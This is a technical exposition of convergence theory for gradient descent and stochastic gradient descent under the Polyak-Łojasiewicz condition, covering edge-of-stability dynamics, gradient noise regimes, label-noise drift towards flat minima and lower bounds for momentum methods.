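A positive-definite tangent kernel is not enough to make the cross-entropy loss satisfy the PL condition. Such a kernel guarantees that changing the parameters can move the outputs in any direction, so the norm of the gradient with respect to the parameters is at least a fixed multiple of the norm of the gradient with respect to the outputs. But cross-entropy is not PL even as a function of the outputs. Aich and colleagues therefore restrict their theorem to the squared loss and leave classification losses to future work.

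A weaker inequality replaces PL for linear classifiers. Suppose that some unit vector a, used as the parameter vector, gives every example a margin of at least γ > 0. Moving along a then raises every margin at a rate of at least γ. Once the current parameters classify every example correctly, the slope of each example's loss is at least 0.72 times the loss itself. Adding up the examples gives

||∇f|| ≥ 0.72γf,

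and gradient flow then keeps the loss below 1/(0.52γ²t), where t is the time since that point.

The slow rate is partly due to the fixed step size. In discussing earlier work on separable data, *Product-Stability* (2026) notes that the curvature vanishes as the parameters go to infinity, which allows ever larger steps. If we divide the gradient by the current loss in the one-parameter example, each step adds about η to w once w is large. That multiplies the loss by about e^(−η), so the decay is exponential again, although the parameter still diverges.

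### More data than parameters

A network also cannot interpolate when its training data contain more information than its parameters can fit. Islamov and colleagues trained Pythia language models with 70 million and 160 million parameters on 1.25 billion and 2.5 billion tokens, respectively. Even if each token counts as a single output, there were about 18 and 16 outputs per parameter. The training losses stayed well above zero. Text also contains identical openings with different continuations, so no choice of parameters could predict every next token with certainty.

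A positive minimum violates PL*, the version of PL with f* replaced by zero, though it does not by itself violate PL. For "almost" overparameterised systems, Liu and colleagues therefore require (1/2)||∇f(w)||² ≥ μf(w) only at those points of a region where f(w) ≥ ε. Below ε, the loss can have any shape, including local minima and saddles. If the region is a ball of radius 2√(2Lf(w(0)))/μ around w(0), gradient descent with η = 1/L reaches a loss below ε in at most about κ log(f(w(0))/ε) steps without leaving the ball.

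How close ε can be to the true minimum depends on how small a μ one accepts. If f satisfies ordinary PL with constant μ and has a minimum f* > 0, then at every point with f(w) ≥ ε,

f(w) − f* ≥ (1 − f*/ε)f(w),

so the relaxed condition holds with constant μ(1 − f*/ε). The three equations w1 + w2 = 1, w1 − w2 = 0 and w1 = 1 have f* = 1/12 and μ = 2. With ε = 1/6, twice the minimum, the relaxed constant is 1. With ε only 1% above the minimum, it is about 0.02, and the guaranteed rate is 100 times slower than under ordinary PL.

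Ordinary PL works better in this example because we know f*. Nobody knows f* for a language model, and using a threshold avoids the need for its exact value. The theorem does not show that any language model meets the relaxed condition. Liu and colleagues conjecture that many large systems behave as if overparameterised from initialisation until training stops.

### Step sizes at the edge of stability

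The convergence proof also requires a step size η below 2/L, where L is the bound on the curvature. At or above that size, the proof does not guarantee that a step lowers the loss, however large the PL constant is.

In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and co-authors showed that training often takes place at this limit. They trained networks by full-batch gradient descent and tracked the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. It typically rose to about 2/η and then hovered there, while the loss fluctuated from step to step but fell over longer periods. They called this the edge of stability and, according to *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026), documented it across architectures, datasets and loss functions. *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* (2025) credits Alex Damian and others with identifying a self-stabilising mechanism that prevents divergence in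 networks but is absent from quadratic losses.

The loss (1/2)(uv − 1)² is an example of this mechanism. The sharpness at a minimiser is u² + v², which is smallest at (1, 1), where it equals 2. If gradient descent starts at (1.5, 0.7) with step size η = 0.9, the nearby minimisers have sharpness of about 2.7, above the limit 2/η ≈ 2.2.

| Step | Loss | PL ratio u² + v² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00125 | 2.74 |
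| 3 | 0.0096 | 2.45 |
| 6 | 0.046 | 3.04 |
| 9 | 0.115 | 1.51 |
| 12 | 0.019 | 2.51 |
| 15 | 0.012 | 1.84 |
| 18 | 0.004 | 2.29 |

The loss rises about ninetyfold in nine steps, although the PL ratio never drops below 1.5. The iterates swing back and forth across the valley by growing amounts. Each swing also moves them along the valley towards (1, 1), where the sharpness is lower. Once the sharpness falls below 2/η, the swings die out, and the run converges to about (1.18, 0.85), where the sharpness is 2.11.

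MacDonald, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Rates for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, prove results of this kind for squared losses with a single output. They describe a point near S by its nearest minimiser, which has sharpness λ, and the signed distance x between the two. A gradient step moves the minimiser along S by about −(ηx²/2)∇λ, which is gradient descent on the sharpness with a step size that grows with the oscillations in x. In suitable coordinates, the step also replaces x by about (1 − ηλ)x + x³.

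The outcome depends on how η compares with 2/λ*, where λ* is the lowest sharpness on S. In the example above, 2/λ* is 1.

- If η is below 2/λ* but too large for the starting point, an unstable phase of finite length gives way to linear convergence. The limit is flatter than the minimisers near the start but is not the flattest.
- If η equals 2/λ*, the iterates approach the flattest minimiser at a distance proportional to 1/√t, so the loss falls only like 1/t.
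- If η is slightly above 2/λ*, the iterates settle into jumping between two points on either side of the flattest minimiser, and the loss never reaches its minimum.

The PL condition holds near S in all three cases because the analysis assumes a positive tangent kernel there. The sublinear rate and the endless oscillation come entirely from the step size.

MacDonald and colleagues verify their assumptions for products of several scalar parameters, and their experiments use a product of five. They call the restriction to one output a severe limitation, because it excludes regression on several data points. The theory also assumes that training starts close to S. They conjecture that ordinary training runs get close to S during the earlier phase in which sharpness rises.

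*Product-Stability* (2026) proves convergence in a setting where the sharpness stays very close to 2/η throughout. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the 2/η threshold from a function of two consecutive iterates whose critical points reproduce the gradient descent update. The threshold changes for optimisers that rescale the gradient, and *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) lists several versions.

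### Tests on real training runs

Measuring the PL ratio during training requires a value for f*, which is rarely known. Researchers usually substitute the final training loss. This makes the ratio look too large, because it understates how far the loss still has to fall.

| Test | Model and data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Islamov and colleagues | three-layer LSTM, a recurrent network, on the text datasets Wikitext-2 and Penn Treebank | PL would need μ of about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
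| Aich and colleagues | four hidden layers of 512 units, handwritten 3s and 8s | PL ratio at least 6.87 from step 20 to step 200 |
| Aich and colleagues | convolutional network on part of CIFAR-10, three random seeds | PL ratio bounded above zero in the stable part of training |

With μ = 10⁻⁷ and a step size of 1, the PL bound guarantees a tenfold reduction in the loss only after about 23 million steps. Islamov and colleagues conclude that PL does not explain the training speed they observed. Using the final loss for f* can only have raised the estimate of μ, so the true constant may be even smaller.

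The same substitution makes the results on handwritten digits less convincing. If the network could reach zero loss, then at a point 0.01 above its final loss of 0.049 the true ratio would be about a sixth of the reported one. Aich and colleagues exclude the last steps from their assessment because the substitution artificially raises the ratio there, and they also exclude the first steps, when the parameters oscillated. The two constants are not directly comparable anyway, because multiplying a loss by a number also multiplies μ, and the number of steps depends on κ rather than on μ alone.

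Islamov and colleagues also tested the aiming condition, which requires the descent direction to point at least partly towards the nearest minimiser. They used the final parameters in place of that minimiser and found that the LSTM violated the condition during the first part of training.

They propose a weaker requirement, the α-β-condition, which applies to the loss fᵢ of each training example. Let w̄ be a minimiser of the average loss f nearest to w, and let fᵢ* be the lowest value that fᵢ can take. For some α > β > 0, every example must satisfy

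∇fᵢ(w)·(w − w̄) ≥ α(fᵢ(w) − fᵢ(w̄)) − β(fᵢ(w) − fᵢ*).

The last term lets an example's descent direction point away from w̄ while its loss is high. Saddles and local minima are therefore possible, but only up to a certain height. At a stationary point, averaging over the examples makes the left-hand side zero, which gives

f(w) − f* ≤ βσ²/(α − β),

where σ² is the gap between f* and the average of the fᵢ*. The guarantee for stochastic gradient descent contains a term of the same size, twice this bound, that does not shrink with more steps. Apart from this term and another that depends on the step size, the bound falls only like 1/K after K steps.

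If the model can fit every example perfectly, σ² is zero and the condition rules out every stationary point that is not a global minimum. It therefore fails for (1/2)(uv − 1)², just as global PL does.

Islamov and colleagues checked the condition by training each model twice with the same random seed, using the final parameters of the first run as w̄ in the second. They found workable pairs (α, β) for fully connected networks on Fashion-MNIST, convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and residual networks with up to 34 layers on CIFAR-100. They also found them for the LSTM, both Pythia models and four larger tasks, including translation and medical image reconstruction. In the fully connected networks, the smallest workable values rose as the width increased from small to medium, then tended to fall at larger widths.

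Finding a pair that fits is weak evidence, however. The tests set fᵢ* to zero. If every example still has a positive loss at the end of the run, raising α and β together increases the slack in every inequality, so some pair always fits a finite run. The smallest β that fits is more informative, because it determines how high a bad stationary point could lie. Islamov and colleagues report that the product βσ² stayed stable across their experiments. They acknowledge that they could check the condition only along the paths their optimisers took.

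## Stochastic gradients: when noise vanishes at the minima and when it does not

Gradient descent goes through the whole training set at every step, which is too slow for large datasets. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws one example i at random and follows the gradient of its loss fᵢ alone:

w(k+1) = w(k) − η∇fᵢ(w(k)).

In this section the training loss f is the average of the fᵢ, so the expected value of ∇fᵢ(w) over the random draw of i is the full gradient ∇f(w). The gradient noise is the difference between ∇fᵢ(w) and ∇f(w). In practice people average the gradients of a small random batch, which reduces the noise without removing it. Under PL, how fast SGD converges depends mainly on whether the noise vanishes on the set of minimisers S.

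### Two kinds of noise

If the model interpolates its data, every fᵢ is zero on S. No fᵢ can be negative, so each one is at its own minimum there and has zero gradient. SGD therefore stops wherever it reaches S. The noise is also small near S. If every fᵢ is L_max-smooth, then ||∇fᵢ||² ≤ 2L_max fᵢ, because a gradient step on fᵢ cannot take it below zero. Averaging over the examples gives

E||∇fᵢ(w)||² ≤ 2L_max f(w),

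where E is the expected value over the draw. Wojtowytsch (2021), in *Stochastic gradient descent with noise of machine learning type*, contrasts noise of this kind, whose variance is at most proportional to the loss, with the classical assumption of a variance bound that is the same everywhere.

If no parameters fit every example, the noise persists at the minimiser. The equations w1 + w2 = 1, w1 − w2 = 0 and w1 = 1 have the least-squares solution (2/3, 1/2), where the gradients of half the squared errors are (1/6, 1/6), (1/6, −1/6) and (−1/3, 0). They sum to zero, but none is zero, so SGD leaves the minimiser at its next step.

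### Linear convergence when the noise vanishes

Suppose f is L-smooth and PL with constant μ, and the model interpolates, so f* = 0. Taking the expected value of the quadratic upper bound over one step gives

E f(w(k+1)) ≤ f(w(k)) − η||∇f(w(k))||² + (Lη²/2) E||∇fᵢ(w(k))||².

PL bounds the second term and the noise bound takes care of the third:

E f(w(k+1)) ≤ (1 − 2ημ + η²L·L_max) f(w(k)).

The expected loss therefore falls exponentially with a constant step size, provided that η is below 2μ/(L·L_max). The best choice is η = μ/(L·L_max), which gives a factor of 1 − 1/(κκ_max) per step, where κ_max = L_max/μ. Raef Bassily, Mikhail Belkin and Siyuan Ma proved a rate of this order in 2018.

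Full gradients allow a step size of η = 1/L, which is κ_max times the step size for SGD. With κ = κ_max = 1,000, gradient descent needs at most about 2,300 steps to reduce the loss tenfold, while the SGD bound guarantees the same reduction only after about 2.3 million steps.

In 2019 Sharan Vaswani, Francis Bach and Mark Schmidt obtained the factor 1 − 1/(Bκ) under a condition called strong growth, E||∇fᵢ||² ≤ B||∇f||². The apparent improvement may be lost because B can be as large as κ_max. In *Aiming towards the minimizers*, Liu, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2023) give an example where each fᵢ is half the squared distance to a smooth surface. Then E||∇fᵢ||² equals 2f, so strong growth near the common intersection of the surfaces is equivalent to PL, with B = 1/μ. They also tracked the ratio of E||∇fᵢ||² to ||∇f||² while training a network with four hidden layers on handwritten digits. The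 ratio grew almost linearly over 1,000 passes through the data, so no fixed B would have fitted a longer run. However, the network used the cross-entropy loss, for which PL also fails, so this result is weak evidence about squared losses.

In another of their experiments on handwritten digits, small-batch SGD and full gradient descent, both with a step size of 0.1, reduced the loss at almost the same rate per step. The ranges of step sizes that led to convergence differed only by a factor of about 20.

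The proof is pessimistic because it treats all the noise as if it pointed in the direction of highest curvature, L, and all the progress as if it came from the direction of lowest curvature, μ.

### The aiming condition

Liu, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues avoid this by tracking the distance to S instead of the loss. Let w̄ be the minimiser nearest to w. The aiming condition requires

∇f(w)·(w − w̄) ≥ θf(w)

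for some θ > 0. They combine it with quadratic growth, f(w) ≥ (μ/2) dist(w, S)², which PL implies. The new distance to S is at most the distance from w(k+1) to the old w̄, so expanding the square gives

E dist(w(k+1), S)² ≤ dist(w(k), S)² − 2ηθf(w(k)) + 2η²L_max f(w(k)).

The only limit on the step size is now η < θ/L_max, and quadratic growth bounds the right-hand side by (1 − ημ(θ − ηL_max)) dist(w(k), S)². With η = θ/(2L_max), each step multiplies the expected squared distance by at most 1 − θ²/(4κ_max). The number of steps is now proportional to κ_max rather than κκ_max.

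The aiming condition does not always hold. The PL spiral function violates it, and the recurrent network of Islamov and colleagues violated it early in training. Near S, however, the condition holds if the loss grows quadratically with distance from S and its Hessian does not change too fast. The loss there is approximately quadratic, and an exact quadratic satisfies ∇f(w)·(w − w̄) = 2f(w), so θ approaches 2 as w approaches S.

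In the aiming condition, w̄ can change from point to point, whereas the older quasar-convexity condition requires the descent direction to point partly towards one fixed minimiser. The difference matters for the loss (1/2)(v − au²)² with a > 0, which satisfies aiming near the origin but is not quasar-convex there with respect to any point on its curve of minimisers.

### The best local rate

Kassing and Kruse (2026), in *Optimal asymptotic rates for (stochastic) gradient descent under the local PL-condition*, determined how fast SGD converges close to a minimiser when f is twice continuously differentiable and PL there. They assume that the noise has expected squared length at most c(f(w) − f*), which holds with c = 2L_max in the setting above. For any step size below 2/(L + c/2), the squared distance to the limit eventually shrinks per step by a factor arbitrarily close to the largest value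 of

(1 − ηλ)² + cη²λ/2

for λ between μ and L. This is the rate for a strongly convex quadratic with the same curvature bounds, and on some quadratics SGD is exactly this slow.

The proof uses Rebjock and Boumal's theorem that S is a smooth surface and that the loss has curvature at least μ in directions perpendicular to it. A change of coordinates flattens S. Motion along S then hardly affects the loss, and in the remaining directions the problem splits into approximately independent one-dimensional quadratics. The curvature λ of each quadratic determines both the rate of progress on it and its sensitivity to noise, so μ and L no longer appear in the same term.

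The table compares the guarantees for L = L_max = 1 and μ = 0.001.

| Method and assumption | Step size | Steps for a tenfold reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, PL | 1 | 2,300 |
| SGD, PL only | 0.001 | 2.3 million |
| SGD, quadratic growth and aiming with θ = 1 | 0.5 | 9,200 |
| SGD close to a minimiser, PL and continuous Hessian | just under 1 | 2,300 |

The third row is for the squared distance to S, and the other rows are for the loss. The last row is asymptotic, and the theorem does not specify how close to S a run must be before the rate applies. But for losses this smooth, the tiny step size in the second row is not needed near S. It is unclear whether it is ever needed far from S for a loss that satisfies PL but not aiming. Liu, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues write only that PL "appears too weak" for a better rate.

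### What a single run can guarantee

A bound on the expected loss describes an average over many runs, but a large model may be trained only once. Markov's inequality converts the bound into one that fails with probability at most δ, but multiplies it by 1/δ. In *Taming the Tails of Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Interpolation Regime*, Galli, Parletta and Paudice (2026) reduced this factor. Under PL and interpolation, they bound the loss after k steps by a multiple of δ^(−1/2)·e^(−ak/κ²), for some constant a. For δ = 0.0001, δ^(−1/2) is 100, while 1/δ is 10,000.

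For strongly convex losses, they also prove that a milder dependence on δ must come with slower exponential decay. SGD can by chance draw only examples that the model already fits, whose gradients are zero. If the model still has an error on one example in 1,000, SGD misses that example in 1,000 consecutive draws with probability 37%, and the loss then does not change.

### When the noise persists

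Suppose now that the noise has expected squared length at most σ² everywhere, including on S. The same one-step argument gives, for η ≤ 1/L,

E f(w(k+1)) − f* ≤ (1 − ημ)(f(w(k)) − f*) + Lη²σ²/2.

The last term no longer shrinks with the loss. Adding up its contributions as a geometric series yields

E f(w(k)) − f* ≤ (1 − ημ)^k (f(w(0)) − f*) + ηLσ²/(2μ).

The expected loss falls exponentially to a plateau whose height is proportional to the step size η. Halving η halves the plateau's height but doubles the time needed to reach it.

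Consider a model with one parameter w and targets yᵢ of +1 and −1, drawn with equal probability. With fᵢ = (1/2)(w − yᵢ)², the minimiser is 0 and μ = L = σ = 1. The expected excess loss settles at η/(4 − 2η), which is 0.026 for η = 0.1 and 0.0025 for η = 0.01. The bound gives 0.05 and 0.005, about twice the actual values.

To get below every plateau, the step size has to shrink. Karimi and colleagues prove that with η(k) = 2/(μ(k + 2κ)),

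E f(w(k)) − f* ≤ 2κ·max{f(w(0)) − f*, σ²/μ} / (k + 2κ),

which is of order 1/k. No choice of step sizes can improve on this order in general. In the example with targets ±1, the step size 1/(k + 1) makes w(k) the average of the first k targets drawn, and its expected excess loss is 1/(2k). Nobody can estimate an unknown mean from k random draws with a smaller order of error.

The schedule requires knowing both L and μ, and μ is usually unknown. Karimi and colleagues mention exponentially decreasing step sizes that avoid this requirement, but the loss may grow exponentially in the early steps.

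### The assumption that contradicted PL

The 2016 paper that named the PL condition stated these two results under a different assumption, E||∇fᵢ(w)||² ≤ C² for all w, which also bounds the norm of the full gradient by C. But a non-constant PL function cannot have bounded gradients. A path that follows the gradient uphill from a point that is not a minimiser never reaches a stationary point, because every stationary point is a minimiser. Along this path, √(f − f*) rises by at least √(μ/2) per unit of distance, so the loss grows without limit and, by the PL inequality, so does the gradient norm.

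Wojtowytsch pointed out the contradiction in 2021, and Karimi and colleagues list it among the criticisms in their retrospective. The original paper avoided it by requiring the bound only at the iterates. The retrospective instead bounds the variance, E||∇fᵢ(w) − ∇f(w)||² ≤ σ², as above, which lets the full gradient grow.

This removes the contradiction, but the new assumption still rules out most least squares problems when SGD samples the examples. The gradient for an input a with target b is a(a·w − b), and for different inputs these gradients drift apart as w moves away from the solution. In the example with three equations, the noise grows in proportion to the distance from (2/3, 1/2) once that distance is large. Robert Gower suggested a version that covers such cases, which bounds the noise only at the minimisers and requires every fᵢ to be smooth. Many recent papers use the more general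 ABC condition,

E||∇fᵢ(w)||² ≤ A(f(w) − f*) + B||∇f(w)||² + C.

The noise vanishes on S if C = 0 and may persist if C > 0.

Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *High-probability bounds for SGD under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition with Markovian noise*, assume that this bound holds for every draw, not only on average. With step sizes proportional to 1/(k + K), where K grows with log(1/δ), they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the excess loss is of order log(k/δ)/(μ²k) at all steps simultaneously. For δ = 0.001 and k = 1,000,000, the logarithm is about 21, whereas Markov's inequality would give a factor of 1,000 and cover only one step. They also allow successive draws to depend on one another, as when a model is passed between computers along a random route through a network. The bound then grows with the square of the time it takes for the route's position to become nearly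 independent of its starting point.

*Almost sure convergence rates of stochastic gradient methods under gradient domination* (Weissmann, Klein and colleagues, 2024) proves that the excess loss of an individual run falls, with probability one, at any polynomial rate slower than 1/k. For flatter minima, where the Łojasiewicz exponent θ is above 1/2, the rate is just short of k^(−1/(4θ − 1)). With θ = 3/4, the exponent for the loss w⁴, that is nearly k^(−1/2), whereas gradient flow without noise achieves t^(−2). *Convergence rate of stochastic gradient descent under Łojasiewicz conditions* (Węgrzyn, 2026) lets the noise change over time. Under PL, if the standard deviation of the noise grows like k^0.1, the excess loss can still fall at almost k^(−0.8).

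### Staying in the region where PL holds

Neural networks satisfy PL only locally, so SGD must stay in the region where PL holds. The path-length bound guarantees this for gradient descent, but SGD is random and stays there only with some probability.

We can bound the chance that a run moves far from S. Suppose aiming and quadratic growth hold at all points within distance 2r of S. While the run is within r of S, its expected squared distance to S falls at each step, whatever happened before. A non-negative quantity with this property has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 times its starting value. A run that starts at distance r/10 from S therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever moving more than r from S.

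In most applications, though, PL holds only in a ball around the starting point, and a run can stay close to S but leave the ball by moving along S. Liu, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues therefore require the descent direction to point partly towards every minimiser in the ball, up to a small error. They show that a run starting within δr of S then stays in the ball of radius r with probability at least 1 − 5δ. Very wide networks meet this requirement because they are almost linear in their parameters within the ball.

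For such networks the result nearly matches the 2020 theorem of Liu, Zhu and Belkin for gradient descent, including a step size that does not depend on μ. However, the ball's radius grows by a factor of 1/δ, where δ is now the failure probability, and the required width grows like the radius to the power 6ℓ + 2 for ℓ hidden layers. With one hidden layer and δ = 0.1, the network would have to be 100 million times wider. It takes less computation to accept a constant failure probability, restart from the same point several times, and keep a run with low loss. Because losses cannot be negative and so cannot cancel, a small batch is enough to recognise a bad run unless nearly all of the loss comes from a few rare examples.

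*Convergence of stochastic gradient descent under a local Łojasiewicz condition* (An and Lu, 2023) extends Chatterjee's ball criterion to SGD for networks of finite width. It assumes noise with variance proportional to the loss and a step size of at most order μ/L². For every δ > 0, if the starting loss is small enough, the run stays in the ball with probability at least 1 − δ. To leave, the run would have to land in the ball's outer shell or cross it in one long jump. Long jumps become unlikely because the steps shrink with the loss. Landing in the shell is improbable when the expected loss is low, because the paper assumes that the loss there is above some positive number.

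This last assumption is restrictive because S must not cross the shell. The hyperbola uv = 1 leaves every ball it enters, so the model uv never satisfies the assumption. An and Lu show that some of Chatterjee's networks do satisfy it. They also describe cases where a run with noise that is only bounded fails to converge inside the ball, even with decreasing step sizes.

### Convergence to a single point

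When the noise vanishes on S, the parameters converge for much the same reason as in gradient descent. The expected length of a step is at most η√(2L_max E f(w(k))). Since E f(w(k)) decays exponentially, the expected lengths have a finite sum, so the path has finite length almost surely. An and Lu use this argument to show that a run converges almost surely to a point with zero loss if it stays in the ball. Kassing and Kruse prove the same for runs that come close enough to a minimiser, again with probability at least 1 − δ.

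Wojtowytsch proves almost sure convergence even when the loss has poor local minima. At such a minimum the loss is positive, so the noise need not vanish and can push the run out. If the loss behaves well where it is very small or very large, and the noise has some chance of moving the run from anywhere in between into the low-loss region, the run eventually reaches that region, stays there, and converges exponentially. But that chance may be tiny, and Wojtowytsch does not expect this to happen within a realistic time in complicated applications that start from a poor initialisation.

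With persistent noise and a constant step size, the parameters never stop moving. Dereich and Kassing (2021), in *Convergence of stochastic gradient descent schemes for Łojasiewicz-landscapes*, prove that if the step sizes decrease suitably and the run stays bounded, the parameters converge almost surely to a single critical point, which under PL is a minimiser. For noise with bounded moments, the step sizes can be proportional to k^(−γ) with 2/3 < γ ≤ 1, though values near 2/3 require bounds on higher moments. The theorem needs only a Łojasiewicz inequality near each critical point, so it also covers networks with analytic activations such as tanh, but for these networks the limit could be a saddle or a poor local minimum.

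This works because the squared step sizes have a finite sum when γ > 1/2. The total variance of independent random steps of size η(k) is proportional to Σ η(k)², so the noise can move the parameters only a finite distance along S. If γ were above 1, the step sizes themselves would also have a finite sum, and the run could stop before reaching a critical point.

### Central limit theorems without a unique minimiser

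The classical result on how far SGD typically ends up from the optimum is about the average of the first k iterates. If the minimiser is unique and the Hessian H there is positive definite, then √k times the error of this average is approximately Gaussian with covariance H⁻¹ΣH⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the gradient noise at the minimiser. When minima are not isolated, H has zero eigenvalues and therefore no inverse, so this formula does not apply.

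Noise also has a different effect along flat directions. Take f(w) = (1/2)(w1 + w2 − 1)², and suppose each gradient has independent noise of variance s² in every direction. The curvature across the line of minimisers is 2, so after a million steps the average of the iterates has a standard deviation of about s/2,000 in that direction. The exact gradient has no component along the line, so it does not correct errors in that direction. With step sizes k^(−0.8), the final position along the line has a standard deviation of about 1.5s, and a longer run does not reduce it.

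A central limit theorem can therefore describe only the error across S. It uses the pseudoinverse of H instead of H⁻¹, which inverts the non-zero eigenvalues and leaves the others at zero. It also evaluates H and Σ at the random point where the run ends. Steffen Dereich and Sebastian Kassing proved a theorem of this type, with the classical 1/√k accuracy, in *Central limit theorems for stochastic gradient descent with averaging for stable manifolds*.

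They use step sizes k^(−γ) with γ between 3/4 and 1, and a rough calculation suggests why. After k steps, the remaining movement along S is of order k^(1/2 − γ). If S is curved, the average of points spread over that distance lies off S by about the square of the distance, k^(1 − 2γ). This is smaller than 1/√k only if γ exceeds 3/4.

Such a theorem gives error bars only for quantities that stay constant along S. A model's outputs on data it fits exactly are constant along S, but its predictions on new inputs may not be.

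### Drift along the valley

Persistent noise can also push the parameters along S in a consistent direction. The clearest case is label noise, where the model could interpolate its data but each target gets a fresh random error every time SGD draws that example. At a minimiser, the resulting steps are multiples of the gradients of the model's outputs, which are perpendicular to S, so to first order the noise moves the parameters off S but not along it.

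The model uv with target 1 shows the second-order effect. Let the label noise be +s or −s with equal probability, and let e be the difference between uv and the noisy target. As in gradient descent, each step multiplies u² − v² by 1 − η²e². With exact labels, e vanishes exponentially fast, so u² − v² soon stops changing. With label noise, e² averages at least s², and u² − v² goes to zero. On the branch of uv = 1 with positive u and v, the only point with u² = v² is (1, 1).

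The next table gives the approximate course of the drift for η = 0.02 and s = 0.5, leaving out the small fluctuations across the valley.

| Step | (u, v) | u² − v² | u² + v² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 0.5) | 3.75 | 4.25 |
| 10,000 | (1.37, 0.73) | 1.34 | 2.40 |
| 20,000 | (1.13, 0.89) | 0.48 | 2.06 |
| 40,000 | (1.02, 0.98) | 0.06 | 2.00 |

A displacement across the valley at (2, 0.5) shrinks by a factor of ten in about 26 steps, while u² − v² takes more than 20,000 steps to shrink by the same factor. The time scale of the drift is 1/(η²s²), so halving the step size makes the drift four times slower.

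The quantity u² + v² is the curvature across the valley, and the drift is gradient descent on this curvature along S, with step size about η²s²/4. MacDonald and colleagues analysed the same mechanism at the edge of stability, where the oscillations across the valley come from a large step size, whereas here the noise maintains them at any step size. Since u² + v² is also the PL ratio, the drift to (1, 1) roughly halves the local PL constant and, for a fixed small step size, the guaranteed convergence rate.

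Zhiyuan Li, Tianhao Wang and Sanjeev Arora proved a general version in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (2021). They assume that S is a smooth surface and that the loss has positive curvature in the directions perpendicular to it, as PL implies for smooth losses. They track where gradient flow started from each SGD iterate would end. As η tends to zero, the motion of this end point over about 1/η² steps approaches a stochastic differential equation on S. For label noise, the random term vanishes, leaving a gradient flow that reduces the trace of the Hessian, the sum of its eigenvalues. In the same year, Alex Damian, Tengyu Ma and Jason Lee showed in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* that, with a small but fixed step size, SGD with label noise approaches a stationary point of the loss plus a penalty. For small steps, this penalty is roughly proportional to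 the same trace.

Decreasing step sizes stop the drift before the parameters reach the flattest minimiser. If η(k) is proportional to 1/k, the sum of η(k)² is finite. This condition makes the parameters settle, but it also makes u² − v² converge to a non-zero value in the two-parameter model.

In the model uv, the drift does not affect predictions, because every point of the curve represents the same function. With a second coefficient, it can. Consider the model x1u1v1 + x2u2v2 with the single training input (1, 2) and target 5. The trace is u1² + v1² + 4(u2² + v2²), and its minimum for given coefficients w1 = u1v1 and w2 = u2v2 is 2|w1| + 8|w2|. Among the solutions of w1 + 2w2 = 5, this is smallest at (5, 0), so the flattest solution does not use the second input coordinate. Gradient descent directly on w1 and w2, started from zero, ends at (1, 2). On the new input (1, 0), the flattest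 solution predicts 5 and the gradient descent solution predicts 1.

Penalties on absolute values favour solutions with many zero coefficients, as in the Lasso, a standard statistical method. Loucas Pillaud-Vivien, Julien Reygner and Nicolas Flammarion (2022) made the connection between label noise and the Lasso precise for models of a similar form in *Label noise (stochastic) gradient descent implicitly solves the Lasso for quadratic parametrisation*. Li, Wang and Arora showed that label noise lets such a model recover a sparse set of coefficients from far fewer examples than coefficients. This preference for sparse solutions helps only if the true coefficients are sparse.

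## Momentum, second-order and layer-wise methods: which guarantees carry over

In 2016, Karimi and colleagues replaced strong convexity with the PL inequality in the convergence proofs of several methods, including one that uses only the signs of the gradient's entries. Each time, they obtained the rate known for strongly convex losses. They recall thinking then that the replacement could work for every algorithm, but momentum turned out to be an important exception.

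A momentum method adds to each gradient step a fraction β of the previous displacement, w(k) − w(k−1), so steps in a consistent direction grow longer. Polyak's heavy ball method takes the gradient at w(k), whereas Nesterov's accelerated method first adds the fraction of the displacement and takes the gradient at the resulting point. On strongly convex losses, Nesterov's method reduces the number of steps from order κ to order √κ, a factor of about 100 when κ = 10,000.

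### No acceleration in the worst case

This gain disappears under L-smoothness and PL alone. In *On the Lower Bound of Minimizing Polyak-Łojasiewicz Functions*, Yue, Fang and Lin construct a hard function for every large enough κ and every small ε. On this function, any method that uses only gradients needs at least a constant times κ log(1/ε) gradient evaluations to shrink the loss by the factor ε. Gradient descent needs only this order of evaluations, so no first-order method improves on its worst case by more than a constant factor.

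Their function has t blocks of T parameters each, with t proportional to log(1/ε) and T to κ. Each parameter has a bowl with a notch in its side, and the run starts with every parameter in its notch, where the slope is zero. Quadratic terms tie neighbouring parameters together like springs, and one more spring pulls the first parameter towards zero. At the start only this last spring is under tension, so the gradient has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1. Once the first parameter moves, it pulls on the second, and so on, so each gradient evaluation sets at most one more parameter in motion. Momentum cannot make a parameter move sooner, because it accumulates nothing for a parameter whose gradient has always been zero.

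All the parameters contribute to the starting height, about 2.07T, but only one contributes to the gradient, so the PL ratio at the start is about 0.24/T. Each block's notches lie lower than those of the block before. Clearing a block takes at least T gradient evaluations, a number proportional to κ, and removes at most about 23% of the remaining height.

The constants in the theorem are poor, and Hermant (2026) estimates the hidden constant at about a million in *Acceleration for Polyak–Łojasiewicz Functions with a Gradient Aiming Condition*. He also ran gradient descent and Nesterov's method on a version of the function with 4,550 parameters and κ = 10⁷, tuning each for the best result after 1,000 steps. Nesterov's method only matched gradient descent. Both made much faster progress than the global bound predicts, because the PL ratio along their paths was thousands of times the global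 PL constant.

Masiha, Kiyavash and Thiran (2026), in *Sharp First-Order Lower Bounds under α-Polyak-Łojasiewicz Conditions*, extended the lower bound to flatter minima, where ||∇f|| ≥ c(f − f*)^θ with θ above 1/2 and at most 1. To bring the loss within ε of f*, any deterministic first-order method needs at least the order of

(L/c²) · ε^(−(2θ − 1))

gradient evaluations, and gradient descent again achieves this. For θ = 3/4, the exponent of w⁴, the count grows like 1/√ε, and for θ = 1 like 1/ε. Smooth convex losses on a bounded region satisfy the inequality with θ = 1, and there Nesterov's method needs only order 1/√ε. So convexity allows an acceleration that the inequality alone does not.

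The theorem requires the inequality only where the loss is at most its starting value. If the inequality held everywhere, any non-constant loss would become steeper than L-smoothness allows where its value is large.

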